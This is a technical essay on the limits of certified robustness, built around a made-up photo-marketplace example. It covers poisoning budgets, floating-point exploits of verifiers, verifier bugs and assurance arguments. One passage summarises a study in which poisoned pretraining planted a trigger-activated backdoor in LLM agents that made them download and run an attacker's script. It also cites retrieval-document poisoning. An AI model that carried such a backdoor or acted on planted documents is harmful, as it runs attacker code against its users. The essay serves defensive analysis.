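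A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, so a file poisoned before then still gets a valid signature. Signatures also rely on the signer being honest. To catch poison before signing, Carlini and colleagues recommend a waiting period. On Wikipedia, giving editors a day instead of five minutes to make corrections would let them undo 90% of vandalism rather than 50%. The marketplace could hold new photos back from training for a month while buyers and moderators report suspicious ones. For web pages, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

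### What the certificate leaves out

Even if at most 45 sellers are compromised, the certificate covers only their influence through the partitioned data.

The most serious omission may be a backdoor in the pretrained weights shared by all 250 models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a backdoor survives later training on clean data in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three language models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that certain file paths call for downloading and running a script from the attacker's website.

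The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so for only 10.5% of requests. Tests on ordinary requests did not reveal the backdoor. The attack still sometimes worked when the poison made up only 0.0005% of the data. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

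Clean training can weaken other kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make a model favour one firm over another. In their largest model, at a poison rate of 0.1%, fine-tuning reduced this effect from 19 percentage points to 2.6. But the company can't assume that its own clean data will remove a backdoor, and would need separate evidence about where the weights came from.

The proof by Levine and Feizi also treats the hash function, the number of parts and the training procedure as fixed. The hash doesn't have to be secret, because the proof already covers attackers who place their examples wherever they do the most damage. But anyone who can edit the list that assigns sellers to parts can spread one seller's photos across every part. A change to the preprocessing code can also affect every model.

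Hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, are less obvious. If the company tries several learning rates and keeps the one that does best on recent uploads, poisoned uploads can influence the choice for all 250 models. The company can instead choose the settings using separate data that it has checked, or tune each model using only that model's own part of the data.

Finally, a training-data certificate does not cover an attacker who replaces the model after training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes supply-chain attacks that pass compromised model files to other users. The certificate also does not cover documents that a language model looks up while answering. The same paper cites an attack on such models that succeeded over 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

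Partition voting requires deterministic training, which makes a replaced model easier to detect. An auditor with the same data, software and hardware can retrain a few randomly chosen models and compare them with the files in use. In the marketplace example, an attacker has to replace at least 46 of the 250 models to overturn the vote, and an auditor who retrains 15 chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one replacement.

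## From the certified function to the running system

Even if the marketplace runs exactly the model files it certified, its service may not compute the certified function. A proof usually treats the network as a formula over real numbers, but the service evaluates that formula with rounded numbers, on photos that other software has decoded and resized. The service then passes the answer to a publishing system with its own rules.

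### Rounding and the order of operations

Networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The 64-bit format gives 1 in either order.

A network adds up thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of photos it handles at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker who supplies the network can exploit this. They hid sums like the one above in a digit classifier, which then behaved normally in some environments and gave wrong answers in others. One such network was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% accurate when the same processor handled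 them one by one.

They then ran ten verifier set-ups on each network to see whether any would issue certificates despite the hidden behaviour:

| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments affected, of eight | Set-ups fooled, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 | 10 |
| Number format (32 or 64 bits) | tested separately | 10 |

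The hardest version never misbehaved in the environments tested, but adding the numbers in other orders would make it misbehave. The verifiers bound the result of exact arithmetic, sometimes very carefully, but the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic.

In 2021 Zombori and colleagues fooled a verifier differently, by exploiting rounding errors in its own optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, it still fooled three of the eight set-ups that gave a result. Tools based purely on bound propagation withstood it.

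The marketplace's sellers don't supply its network, but an outside vendor might. To rule out such a backdoor, the company could fix the hardware, library version and batch size, and use a verifier that follows the same order of operations with the same rounding. Szász and colleagues expect practical verification to need strong assumptions like these. They offer no verifier that works when the order of operations varies at random.

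### Attacks on networks that nobody has tampered with

Rounding can also help an attacker who controls only the input. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that they had trained normally and checked with an exact verifier:

1. Dim a photo until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Ask the verifier for the image in the certified ball with the smallest margin.
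3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors push the network's answer over the boundary.

They tried this on 32 photos from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network. They found a wrong prediction inside the verified region in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least precise method failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 photos, and the other four each failed on 6 to 16.

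An incomplete verifier gave some protection because its bounds were looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST digits but none of the dimmed ones, which were too close to the limit for those bounds. When Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they fooled this verifier too.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, broke certificates without dimming photos or altering networks. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the certified radius should be exact. But rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. They moved the input towards the boundary by the computed radius and then tried neighbouring floating-point values. This broke the certificate for more than half of randomly generated linear classifiers, and for up to 15% of the inputs to a digit network. The rates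 fell but stayed above zero when they also guarded against rounding errors in measuring the size of the change.

For most photos, overstating the radius in the last decimal place hardly matters to a seller, who can alter the picture far more visibly. Both papers warn against relying on a small safety allowance subtracted from every radius, because the error grows with the number of operations and depends on the network. Jin and colleagues found attacks that worked even after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

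Another option is a network that uses only a coarse grid of numbers. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of 0.1, so every sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. If the total rounding error is below 0.005, rounding the sum to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact result on any hardware. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust. The company would also have to certify the coarse network itself, since compressing a certified network produces a new function with different scores.

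### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it may seem immune to rounding inside it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that the problem can arise earlier, when the computer adds the noise. Their classifier takes a single pixel value x and checks whether

(x − a) + a = x

for a fixed number a. In exact arithmetic this always holds. In floating-point arithmetic it holds for practically every noisy copy of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The classifier can therefore tell which number the noise was added to, whereas the smoothing theorem relies on the two noise clouds overlapping.

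With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.9 around a, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away. For CIFAR-10 photos, a version of the trick gave a certified radius of 3.8 at σ = 1. But raising 512 of a photo's 3,072 values by one brightness step, a change of size 0.09, changed the answer.

A dishonest vendor could build this trick into a filter to obtain large certificates on a known test set and let an ordinary network handle all other photos. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in the ordinary networks they tested. Their remedy rounds every noisy value to a whole brightness step and uses random bits to draw the rounded value directly, which avoids the uncontrolled addition. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius they report.

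The remedy adds almost no time if all the photos share one set of noise. Certifying an ImageNet photo with 10,000 noisy copies then took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65, but it took 129 seconds with fresh noise for each photo. Reused noise is acceptable for measuring certified accuracy on a test set, but live uploads need fresh noise, as explained earlier, so the marketplace would have to accept the longer runtime or write a faster sampler.

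The theorem also assumes that the base classifier's answers don't depend on earlier inputs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. A live service could break the same assumption by switching to an updated model while counting votes for a photo.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Some false certificates come from ordinary programming errors. In the 2026 verification competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list 955 such answers for Agate (an early prototype), 94 for the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck and PyRAT, in second and third place, had none.

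The organisers often don't know the right answer to a problem. They count a certificate as wrong if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an error that no tool exposes goes unnoticed. Until 2026 they also accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so a certificate and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers also run the network on that input in one fixed software environment, and they penalise the certificate only if the output violates the property with no tolerance.

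In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of a ball while resisting attacks everywhere else in it. They kept the 206 points that strong attacks couldn't find. Each of these balls contains a misclassified point, so any certificate for it is false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both issued false certificates for networks with average pooling, a step that replaces blocks of values by their average. On one network, both tools certified all nine balls. They share a software library, which assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. Its developers fixed the error after seeing the test cases. A 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, falsely certified at least 90% of the balls for two vision transformers, and its developers could only guess at the cause.

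Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The test also becomes less useful once developers know the answers. Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems to prevent this, but in the competition version that Kaulen and colleagues describe, it is public that every problem has a counterexample.

The marketplace would have stronger evidence if the verifier produced a proof that a small separate program could check, because the company would then need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point to OpenDP, an open privacy library whose contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it, as a model for certification software.

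### Resizing and compression

A certificate applies to the numbers that enter the network, but sellers upload files. Suppose the filter works on photos of 224 by 224 pixels and a seller uploads one of 2,240 by 2,240.

If the resizing software keeps one pixel from each ten-by-ten block, only 1% of the uploaded pixels reach the filter. The seller can use those pixels for a picture of a handbag and the other 99% for a picture of a knife. The filter receives only the handbag and may issue a valid certificate for "accept". Buyers who open the full-size photo see a knife with some specks on it. The company can prevent this by publishing only the small version that the filter checked.

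Averaging each block is safer because it shrinks the Euclidean size of any change by at least a factor of ten. A certificate at 0.5 for the small photo therefore covers changes of up to 5 in the upload. Still, a change of 5 spread evenly over all the pixels shifts each one by only a third of a brightness step.

Compression is harder to handle because it rounds. JPEG, the usual photo format, stores the strength of each brightness pattern as a multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, a value of 7.9 becomes 0 and a value of 8.1 becomes 16, so a change of 0.2 grows to 16. If the service recompresses uploads before it classifies them, a radius computed after compression doesn't give a useful radius for the upload.

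With randomized smoothing, the company can treat recompression, resizing and the network together as the base classifier, since the theorem holds for any classifier. It adds the noise to the uploaded pixels and runs all three steps on each noisy copy. The certificate then covers the upload, but each copy the company has to process is now a full-size photo.

Even harmless differences between programs can exceed a certified radius. If the test software and the live service decode the same 224 by 224 photo to values that all differ by one brightness step, the two versions are 1.5 apart, three times the radius of 0.5. The company should therefore compute its test certificates on the output of the live service's decoder.

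### Refusals inside the certified radius

Every certificate for a smoothed classifier concerns the answer that would win a vote over infinitely many noisy copies. In practice the company counts a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet photos, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified ball. The earlier photo, with σ = 0.5, has a lower limit of 0.989 on the share of "flag" votes and a certified radius of 1.15. If the seller changes the photo by a distance of 1.0, the share of "flag" votes may fall to 61%, although "flag" is still the true winner. With 100 copies and an alpha of 0.001, the procedure requires at least 67 votes for one class, so it may abstain in about 85% of runs.

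The company can calculate a smaller radius within which the filter will almost always answer. For this photo, the table gives the distance within which at most one run in 1,000 abstains:

| Noisy copies | Share of votes needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1.10 |

More copies bring the distance closer to 1.15, but the company can avoid using 10,000 for every photo. It can start with 100, use 1,000 new copies for the 12% of photos that remain undecided, and 10,000 for the 4% still undecided after that. This takes about 620 copies per photo on average and leaves roughly 1% without an answer, though the three stages have to share one error allowance. Sellers can exploit this too, since a photo that reaches the last stage needs 111 times as many copies as one that stops at the first.

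If "accept" also requires a certificate at radius r, smaller changes can cause refusals. A photo with a certified radius of R may lose the required certificate after a change of only R − r. GhostCert, the spoofing attack described earlier, often produced such refusals as a by-product.

Poisoned training data could have the same effect. A seller might train the filter to split its votes on any photo with a certain logo. Tests that check only for wrong answers would miss this, because the filter gives no answer on those photos.

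### What each fallback does to the claim

Suppose a moderator needs ten seconds per photo and works seven hours a day, which makes 2,520 photos. The refusals among one million daily uploads would then require the following staff, in addition to the moderators who check flagged photos:

| Refusal rate | Photos per day | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 16 |
| 12% | 120,000 | 48 |
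| 30% | 300,000 | 120 |

The 30% row is the earlier case in which every accepted photo needs a certificate.

*Accepting refused photos* needs no extra staff, but it undermines the operator's claim. If sellers upload 5,000 photos of prohibited goods a day and the filter abstains on 1% of them, 50 reach the listings without any attack, while the claim allows only ten. A seller who does attack the filter only has to make it abstain, which can take a smaller change to the photo than making it answer wrongly.

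*Rejecting them* protects the claim but harms honest sellers. At a refusal rate of 12%, the company would reject nearly 120,000 harmless photos a day. Many sellers would upload them again, which adds to the number of attempts the company has to allow for. The operator's claim doesn't cover any of this harm, so the company would need a second claim that limits how many harmless photos it rejects.

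*Sending them to review* makes the claim depend on the moderators. Suppose the filter flags 4,400 of the 5,000 prohibited photos, refuses 600 and accepts none. If moderators wrongly release 0.1% of the flagged photos and 1% of the refused ones, about ten prohibited photos get through each day, which uses up the whole allowance. The higher error rate for refused photos is plausible because only one in 200 of them shows prohibited goods, so moderators may stop looking carefully.

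Review capacity is also limited. With 50 moderators for refused photos, the marketplace can check 126,000 a day. At a refusal rate of 12%, just over 6,000 additional refusals a day would make the backlog grow. Under the assumptions used earlier, sellers could cause that many with about 600 accounts, at a total cost of $3,000. Honest sellers would then wait longer and longer, and the company would come under pressure to publish photos unchecked. If it did, attackers could get photos past the filter by overloading review. The company should therefore decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, and test that rule as part of the system.

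### Errors without harm and harm without errors

A wrong classification need not cause harm. If a car's camera misses a stop sign in one frame, the car can still recognise it in the next. Suppose the software ignores a sign only if the classifier misses it in at least eight of ten frames. With independent errors and a miss rate of 10% per frame, the software would ignore fewer than one sign in a million. But a sticker on the sign appears in every frame, so the errors are no longer independent, and the classifier may miss the sign in all ten. Single-frame accuracy could be the same in both cases.

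The car can also recognise every sign and still brake too late, and the marketplace can publish prohibited goods even when the filter makes no mistakes. A seller might replace the photo after approval, or the service might publish a photo automatically when the filter takes too long to respond. If such a fault affects one in 500 prohibited photos, ten of the 5,000 get through each day. The publishing software therefore has to be at least as reliable as the filter, and none of the certificates provides evidence of that.

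Cullen, Montague and colleagues ask how the other parts of an organisation, such as fixed rules, screening programs and human operators, should use a certified radius. For the marketplace, a simple approach is to follow each photo from upload to publication and record which component made the final decision. Testers can then upload known prohibited photos and count how many appear in the listings. This also catches faults in the queue and the publishing software, which a test of the filter alone would miss.

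### Certificates for sequences of decisions

A robot acts on one camera image after another, and each action affects what it sees next. Suppose every image along a planned route has a certificate for the chosen action. Then an attacker who alters each image by less than its certified radius can't change any action, so the robot follows the same route if its surroundings are otherwise predictable.

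If 99% of images have such a certificate, independently of each other, all the images in a run of 200 are certified only 13% of the time. At the first uncertified image, the robot may take a different action and reach places that the planned images didn't show. The certificates for the rest of the original route are still true, but they no longer apply to what the robot sees. To cover the alternatives, a developer would have to certify every route that could branch off, and each uncertified image adds more routes.

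A verifier can instead analyse the controller and the robot's motion together. Suppose the robot's position starts between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves it by −0.5 times its position. The robot's distance from zero then halves at every step. Interval bounds ignore the link between position and movement, as with the two-pixel filter, so adding [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. After ten steps the bound on the distance is about 58, while the true distance is at most about 0.001.

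Linear bounds keep the link and give the right answer here. They show that every position between −1 and 1 leads to another position in that range. Checking one step is therefore enough to guarantee that the robot never leaves the range, provided the description of its motion is correct.

If the description is imperfect, the robot needs a safety margin like the one Trakas and colleagues certify. Suppose h is the current distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller chooses a movement after which the predicted distance, minus the margin c, is at least a fixed share of h. With a share of 80% and a margin of 0.1 metres, a robot one metre from the obstacle must have a predicted distance of at least 0.9 metres after the movement.

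If the robot ends up 0.2 metres closer than predicted, it may be 0.7 metres away, which breaks the 80% rule without causing a collision. At a starting distance of 0.1 metres, the predicted distance only has to be 0.18 metres, so the same error can cause a collision. The margin's failure rate therefore isn't a collision rate.

Trakas and colleagues limit the probability of breaking the rule at each step, so the guarantee weakens over a long run. With a limit of 10% per step, the chance of getting through 50 steps without a violation could be as low as 0.5%. For a 99% chance of no violation over 1,000 steps, the limit would have to be about one in 100,000. Certifying that limit with their test at 95% confidence would take around 300,000 steps without an excessive error.

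A certificate can also expire when the buffer described earlier runs out. Suppose the acceptable risk is 10%, the controller tests against 5%, and the risk can rise by at most 0.05 percentage points per step. In the worst case, the five-point buffer runs out 100 steps after the test begins. The test itself takes at least 59 steps, which leaves at most 41 steps to use the certificate. To reduce this loss of usable steps, Trakas and colleagues allow several tests to run in parallel.

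The method depends on its fallback, a large starting margin that the designers know is safe. The marketplace falls back on a queue of tired moderators, and nobody has a comparable guarantee that their decisions are safe.

The marketplace retrains the filter on past uploads, so its decisions also affect later ones. If it treats accepted photos as examples of permitted goods, every prohibited photo that gets through becomes a training example with the wrong label. The operator's claim allows ten a day, which would exceed a poisoning budget of 45 photos within five days. A filter that meets its claim every month could therefore lose its poisoning certificate within the first month, unless the company has people check the accepted photos before training on them.

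## Assembling a security argument from certificates and other premises

The operator claims that at most 300 photos of prohibited goods reach the listings in any 30 days. If sellers make 5,000 attempts a day, or 150,000 in that period, the claim allows up to 0.2% of attempts to succeed. The marketplace figures are still invented and only illustrate how the parts of the argument combine.

The company can build the argument in two ways. It can certify test photos before deployment and then run the filter on uploads without computing certificates, or it can compute a certificate for every upload the filter would accept.

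### The offline argument

Call an unmodified photo of prohibited goods "ordinary" if it is of the kind the company tested. The number of prohibited photos that the filter accepts in 30 days is then at most

O + W + C + D

where the letters count attempts of the following kinds:

- **O, outside changes:** the upload is not within the certified radius of any ordinary photo.
- **W, weak base inputs:** the upload starts from an ordinary photo that the filter would not both classify correctly and certify.
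- **C, false certificates:** the upload starts from a photo that would get a false certificate.
- **D, departures:** the software or model that handles the upload differs from what the company certified.

If an attempt belongs to none of these groups, the filter flags its base input, the certificate is true, the upload lies inside the certified ball, and the service computes the certified function. The service therefore flags the upload. So every accepted photo belongs to at least one group, and the sum holds even if the groups overlap or depend on each other.

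| Group | Illustrative assumption | Attempts in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes | 2% of attempts | 3,000 |
| Weak base inputs | 1% of attempts | 1,500 |
| False certificates | alpha of 10^-9 per run | 0.0002 |
| Departures | 1 upload in 5,000 | 30 |

The total is about 4,530, fifteen times the limit. False certificates add very little to this total because the company corrected alpha for repeated runs, but an uncorrected alpha of 0.001 would have added 150. A smoothed classifier's live votes can also be wrong by chance, so they need a similarly small alpha.

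Under the split assumed earlier, the 1,500 weak base inputs consist of 300 photos that the filter accepts as they are, 450 that sellers could disguise within the radius, and 750 that are safe but hard to prove safe. The 300 photos already accepted are enough to use up the whole allowance.

Moderators' mistakes also count towards the operator's claim. If moderators wrongly release 0.1% of flagged photos, that adds about 150.

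Some departures, such as a poisoned training set or the wrong model file, affect every upload at once. Suppose the chance of this is 1% per period. Adding 1% of 150,000, or 1,500 photos, to the sum would be misleading, because the true number is zero in most periods and could be 150,000 in a period when it happens. The company should instead separately state a 1% chance that the calculation does not apply.

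*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this bound that covers only weak base inputs. If an attacker changes each input by no more than the certified radius, the model's accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy on unmodified inputs. The theorem assumes that the attacker may alter every input but does not choose which inputs the model receives. Sellers can choose which photos to submit, so the 1% in the table applies only to those who don't select among their photos.

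### Why outside changes have no fixed rate

The 2% in the table might come from disguised photos that moderators caught last year, in which case it describes what sellers did against last year's filter. If the new filter resists small changes, sellers have a reason to make larger ones or to stage new photos, and all 150,000 attempts could then fall outside the certified set. A larger sample of last year's photos would not help, because the rate depends on what sellers decide to do next.

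The company can respond by limiting the claim to sellers who change ordinary photos by less than the certified radius. The narrower claim is honest, but it may exclude most real attacks. At a Euclidean radius of 0.14, a seller can change only about 1,300 of the 150,528 numbers in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, even if each changes by only one brightness step.

Alternatively, another control can deal with outside changes. For example, a moderator at the marketplace might check every listing from a new account, whatever the filter's answer. The company then needs evidence about the control itself. Kläs and colleagues considered a similar problem, detecting when car components receive inputs outside their intended scope. They found no reasonable way to quantify how well advanced detectors catch such inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The marketplace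 can hire people to attack the control, but the result is evidence only about attackers of similar skill.

### The online argument

The second version uses the earlier rule that the service publishes a photo automatically only if its "accept" has a certificate at radius r. The filter then gives an accepted upload the same answer as any original less than r away, so an accepted photo of prohibited goods must come from one of these sources:

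- an ordinary photo that the filter already accepts by mistake
- a change outside the certified set
- a false certificate or a departure

This reduces the weak base inputs from 1,500 to 300. A photo that the filter flags without a certificate no longer counts as weak, because a small change cannot turn its "flag" into a certified "accept". The company must still count every ordinary photo that the filter wrongly accepts, even one without a certificate, since a seller might change it slightly so that it gets one.

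The company also has to measure certified accuracy on prohibited photos for the offline argument, but only the ordinary error rate on unmodified ones for the online argument.

Without outside changes, the total falls from about 1,680 to 480, which is still too high. As explained earlier, the average has to be about 260 for the count to stay within 300 in nearly all periods. Moderators' mistakes and departures account for 180 of that, which leaves 80 for the filter's errors on unmodified photos, a rate of 0.053%. To show this rate with 95% confidence, the company needs to test about 5,600 photos without a failure.

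Outside changes make the target much harder to reach. Suppose hired testers who are allowed to stage new photos get 4% of them accepted. If sellers do equally well, they would get 6,000 photos accepted in 30 days. If the check on new accounts stops 99% of these, 60 remain, and the filter can make only 20 errors on ordinary photos. The company would then need to test about 22,500 photos without a failure.

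#### Computation and refusals

Mangal and colleagues think smoothing requires too much computation to use on live inputs, and they recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which need one run per input. For the marketplace, the computation may cost less than handling refusals. At the 2019 speed of about 1.1 milliseconds per run, 2,000 runs on each of one million uploads would occupy about 26 graphics processors, while the ImageNet refusal rate of 30% would require 120 extra moderators. The 2,000 runs would take 2.2 seconds per image, which is too long for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

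The refusal rate would probably be somewhat higher than 30%. At this radius, with σ = 0.5, lowering alpha from 0.001 to 10^-9 raises the share of noisy copies that the classifier must label "accept" from about 64% to 68%.

Sellers can also cause refusals on purpose, as described earlier. Mangal and colleagues mention this as a way to make the model less useful, but in the marketplace it could also affect security. If sellers get all their prohibited photos refused instead of flagged, and moderators miss 1% of them, 1,500 reach the listings.

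*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a 2026 survey of communication systems that transmit meaning rather than exact data, also recommends using certificates during operation by attaching them to outputs and linking them to refusals or fallbacks. The marketplace should keep these certificates internal.

### Evidence for and against each premise

The first section listed eight premises that the operator's claim depends on. For each one, the table gives the evidence, a finding that would defeat the premise, and a way to notice if it fails later.

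| Premise | Supporting evidence | Defeating finding | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers stay inside the set, and labels stay the same there | Measured distances of caught disguises; people try to change the label within the radius | Sellers succeed with larger changes, or people change the label | Distances of newly caught disguises |
| The filter is right about the base input, and the company knows whether it is unmodified | Labelled photos of known origin; for online use, the ordinary error rate | Test photos turn out to be altered or wrongly labelled | Random checks of accepted uploads, including those with large radii |
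| Photos far from natural ones do not get through | Tests by people who may stage any photo | A method of staging photos that passes repeatedly | Reported photos, grouped by method |
| Test results hold in operation | A fresh random sample of uploads, with results for each class | Error rate above the limit | A running score that allows repeated checks |
| They hold when sellers choose the photo | Results for each kind of goods; tests in which attackers choose | One kind of goods with many weak photos | Acceptances by kind of goods and seller |
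| Repeated attempts stay within the limit | Tests with as many attempts as the claim allows | A tester learns to pass regularly | Attempts per seller; copies of reported photos |
| Poisoning stays within the budget | Identity checks, provenance records, signed files | More compromised sources than the budget covers | Retraining of randomly chosen models |
| The service computes the certified function and acts on it correctly | Checked proofs; test uploads followed to publication | A false certificate or a publishing fault | Daily test uploads; checks of model files |

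Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automatic reviews of assurance arguments, distinguishes a rebuttal, a supported counter-argument, from an undercutting defeater, which adds facts that weaken the argument. Moderators would rebut the operator's claim by finding 400 prohibited photos in one month's listings. If an auditor found that the company had trained the filter on its test photos, that would undercut the evidence, though the claim may still be true.

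A bug in the certification software can undercut a certificate in the same way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in Leino and colleagues' software, two of them bugs and one due to floating-point arithmetic. One bug miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights. An attacker who supplied a network's initial weights could make the software certify inputs that were not robust, even after someone else had trained the network for robustness.

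*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how serious it is. This matters most when the company dismisses a defeater. Suppose an engineer dismisses staged photos because few sellers have used them. The record would show that the decision assumes sellers won't change their habits, and that up to 150,000 attempts depend on that assumption. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. The total of 260, for example, relies partly on a guess that departures affect one upload in 5,000, so it is less precise than it looks.

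### Published argument templates

Several groups have published templates for arguments about systems with learned components. These templates cover much of the marketplace's argument, but most concern safety, where nobody is trying to make the system fail.

Dong and colleagues replace the claim that a system is acceptably safe with a list of requirements. A separate argument must show that meeting them makes the system safe enough. Dong and colleagues then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to a system failure, to give each component a share of the permitted risk. In the marketplace's fault tree, any one of the four causes is enough for a prohibited photo to get past the filter, which gives the sum O + W + C + D.

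The limit of 300 also needs justification. Dong and colleagues list principles from safety regulation, including a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. If moderators checked every upload without a filter and missed 1% of prohibited photos, 1,500 would get through in 30 days, so a limit of 300 would satisfy that rule.

The calculation by Kläs and colleagues is the closest to the sum above. They add together the rates of test failures, inputs outside the intended scope, and labelling errors, cautiously assuming that every wrong label hides a failure. With 100,000 photos of stop signs and one wrong label in 1,000, the number of observed misses must be below 64 instead of 149. That labelling error rate is nearly twice the 0.053% left for the marketplace's filter, so the company would need several people to check each test label.

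They also subtract failures that the component detects during operation. In their example, it flags 85 of about 200 failures, so they conclude with high confidence that it detects at least 30% of failures. The marketplace cannot subtract detected failures in the same way, because a seller can look for failures that trigger no warning.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) give the template closest to a security argument. They divide the protection of a language-model application into five layers, from limits on who can submit a request to warnings about the finished output. A sixth layer reviews incidents and updates the argument. They assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge the argument by how well the system deals with them.

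Their example arguments contain neither certificates nor probabilities, so they could not support a limit of 300 photos. They also cover only models that receive no further training, since continued training would require new evidence. The marketplace retrains its filter, so it would have to repeat its measurements each time.

Other templates deal with change directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes one for a system that adapts over time, and general templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds patterns for models that keep changing and for comparing risks when the right answers are unknown. The marketplace could use these templates and patterns to list which evidence is no longer valid after it retrains the filter.

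### From an overclaim to a defensible claim

A marketing department might turn the technical results into this sentence:

> Our image filter is certified robust, so sellers cannot get prohibited goods past it.

The sentence omits the certified radius, the filter's ordinary errors, the moderators and the number of attempts. It also makes a property of individual predictions sound like a property of the whole marketplace.

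A certificate's claim can be narrow, as it is in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. According to *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026), a certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one product version, in one configuration, against a written list of requirements, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it does not cover the next version. A product can get a certificate even if nobody examined its most-used features.

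With the same care, and with online certificates, the marketplace could write:

> Filter version 4.2, in the upload service as configured on 1 September, publishes a photo automatically only if its "accept" decision has a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. In our test, it accepted none of 5,600 unmodified photos of prohibited goods, drawn at random from August's uploads. Suppose sellers make at most 150,000 attempts in 30 days, use photos like these without selecting among them, and change them by less than 0.14. We then estimate that at most 260 will reach the listings on average, including those due to moderators' mistakes and software faults. The estimate does not cover larger changes or specially staged photos, and testers got 40 of 1,000 staged photos past the filter. This statement expires when we retrain the filter.

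A reader can check every number in this version. The estimate also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model and that the moderators' error rate stays the same, so the company should publish its evidence for both.

### The dispute over whether certificates give security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and that the word "guarantee" may mislead users. Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues argued that certifying robustness to small changes is useful in practice because models in security-critical use must have at least that much robustness.

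Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model with online certificates returns an answer, the input is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate does not show whether somebody has attacked the input. These claims are compatible because Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the certified radius, and they call an input adversarial only if the attacker's change has altered the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under that assumption, but add that it may still be wrong and that the attacker may exceed the radius.

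GhostCert, the spoofing attack described earlier, obtained valid certificates for wrong classes by altering photos by more than the certified radius, so the theorem of Mangal and colleagues did not apply.

The marketplace's figures give some support to the minimum requirement. Without robustness to small changes, sellers could disguise 450 photos that the filter would otherwise flag, more than the whole allowance. The company could run known attacks to look for these weak photos, but a better attack might also break some of the 750 it could not prove safe. The online certificates protect all 1,200 against every change within the radius.

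The same figures also support Cullen and colleagues, because the certificates don't address the 300 ordinary errors or any outside changes. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity between images in general, so norm balls are where proofs are possible. That is a good reason for research to start with norm balls, but it leaves the largest group of attacks outside the proof.

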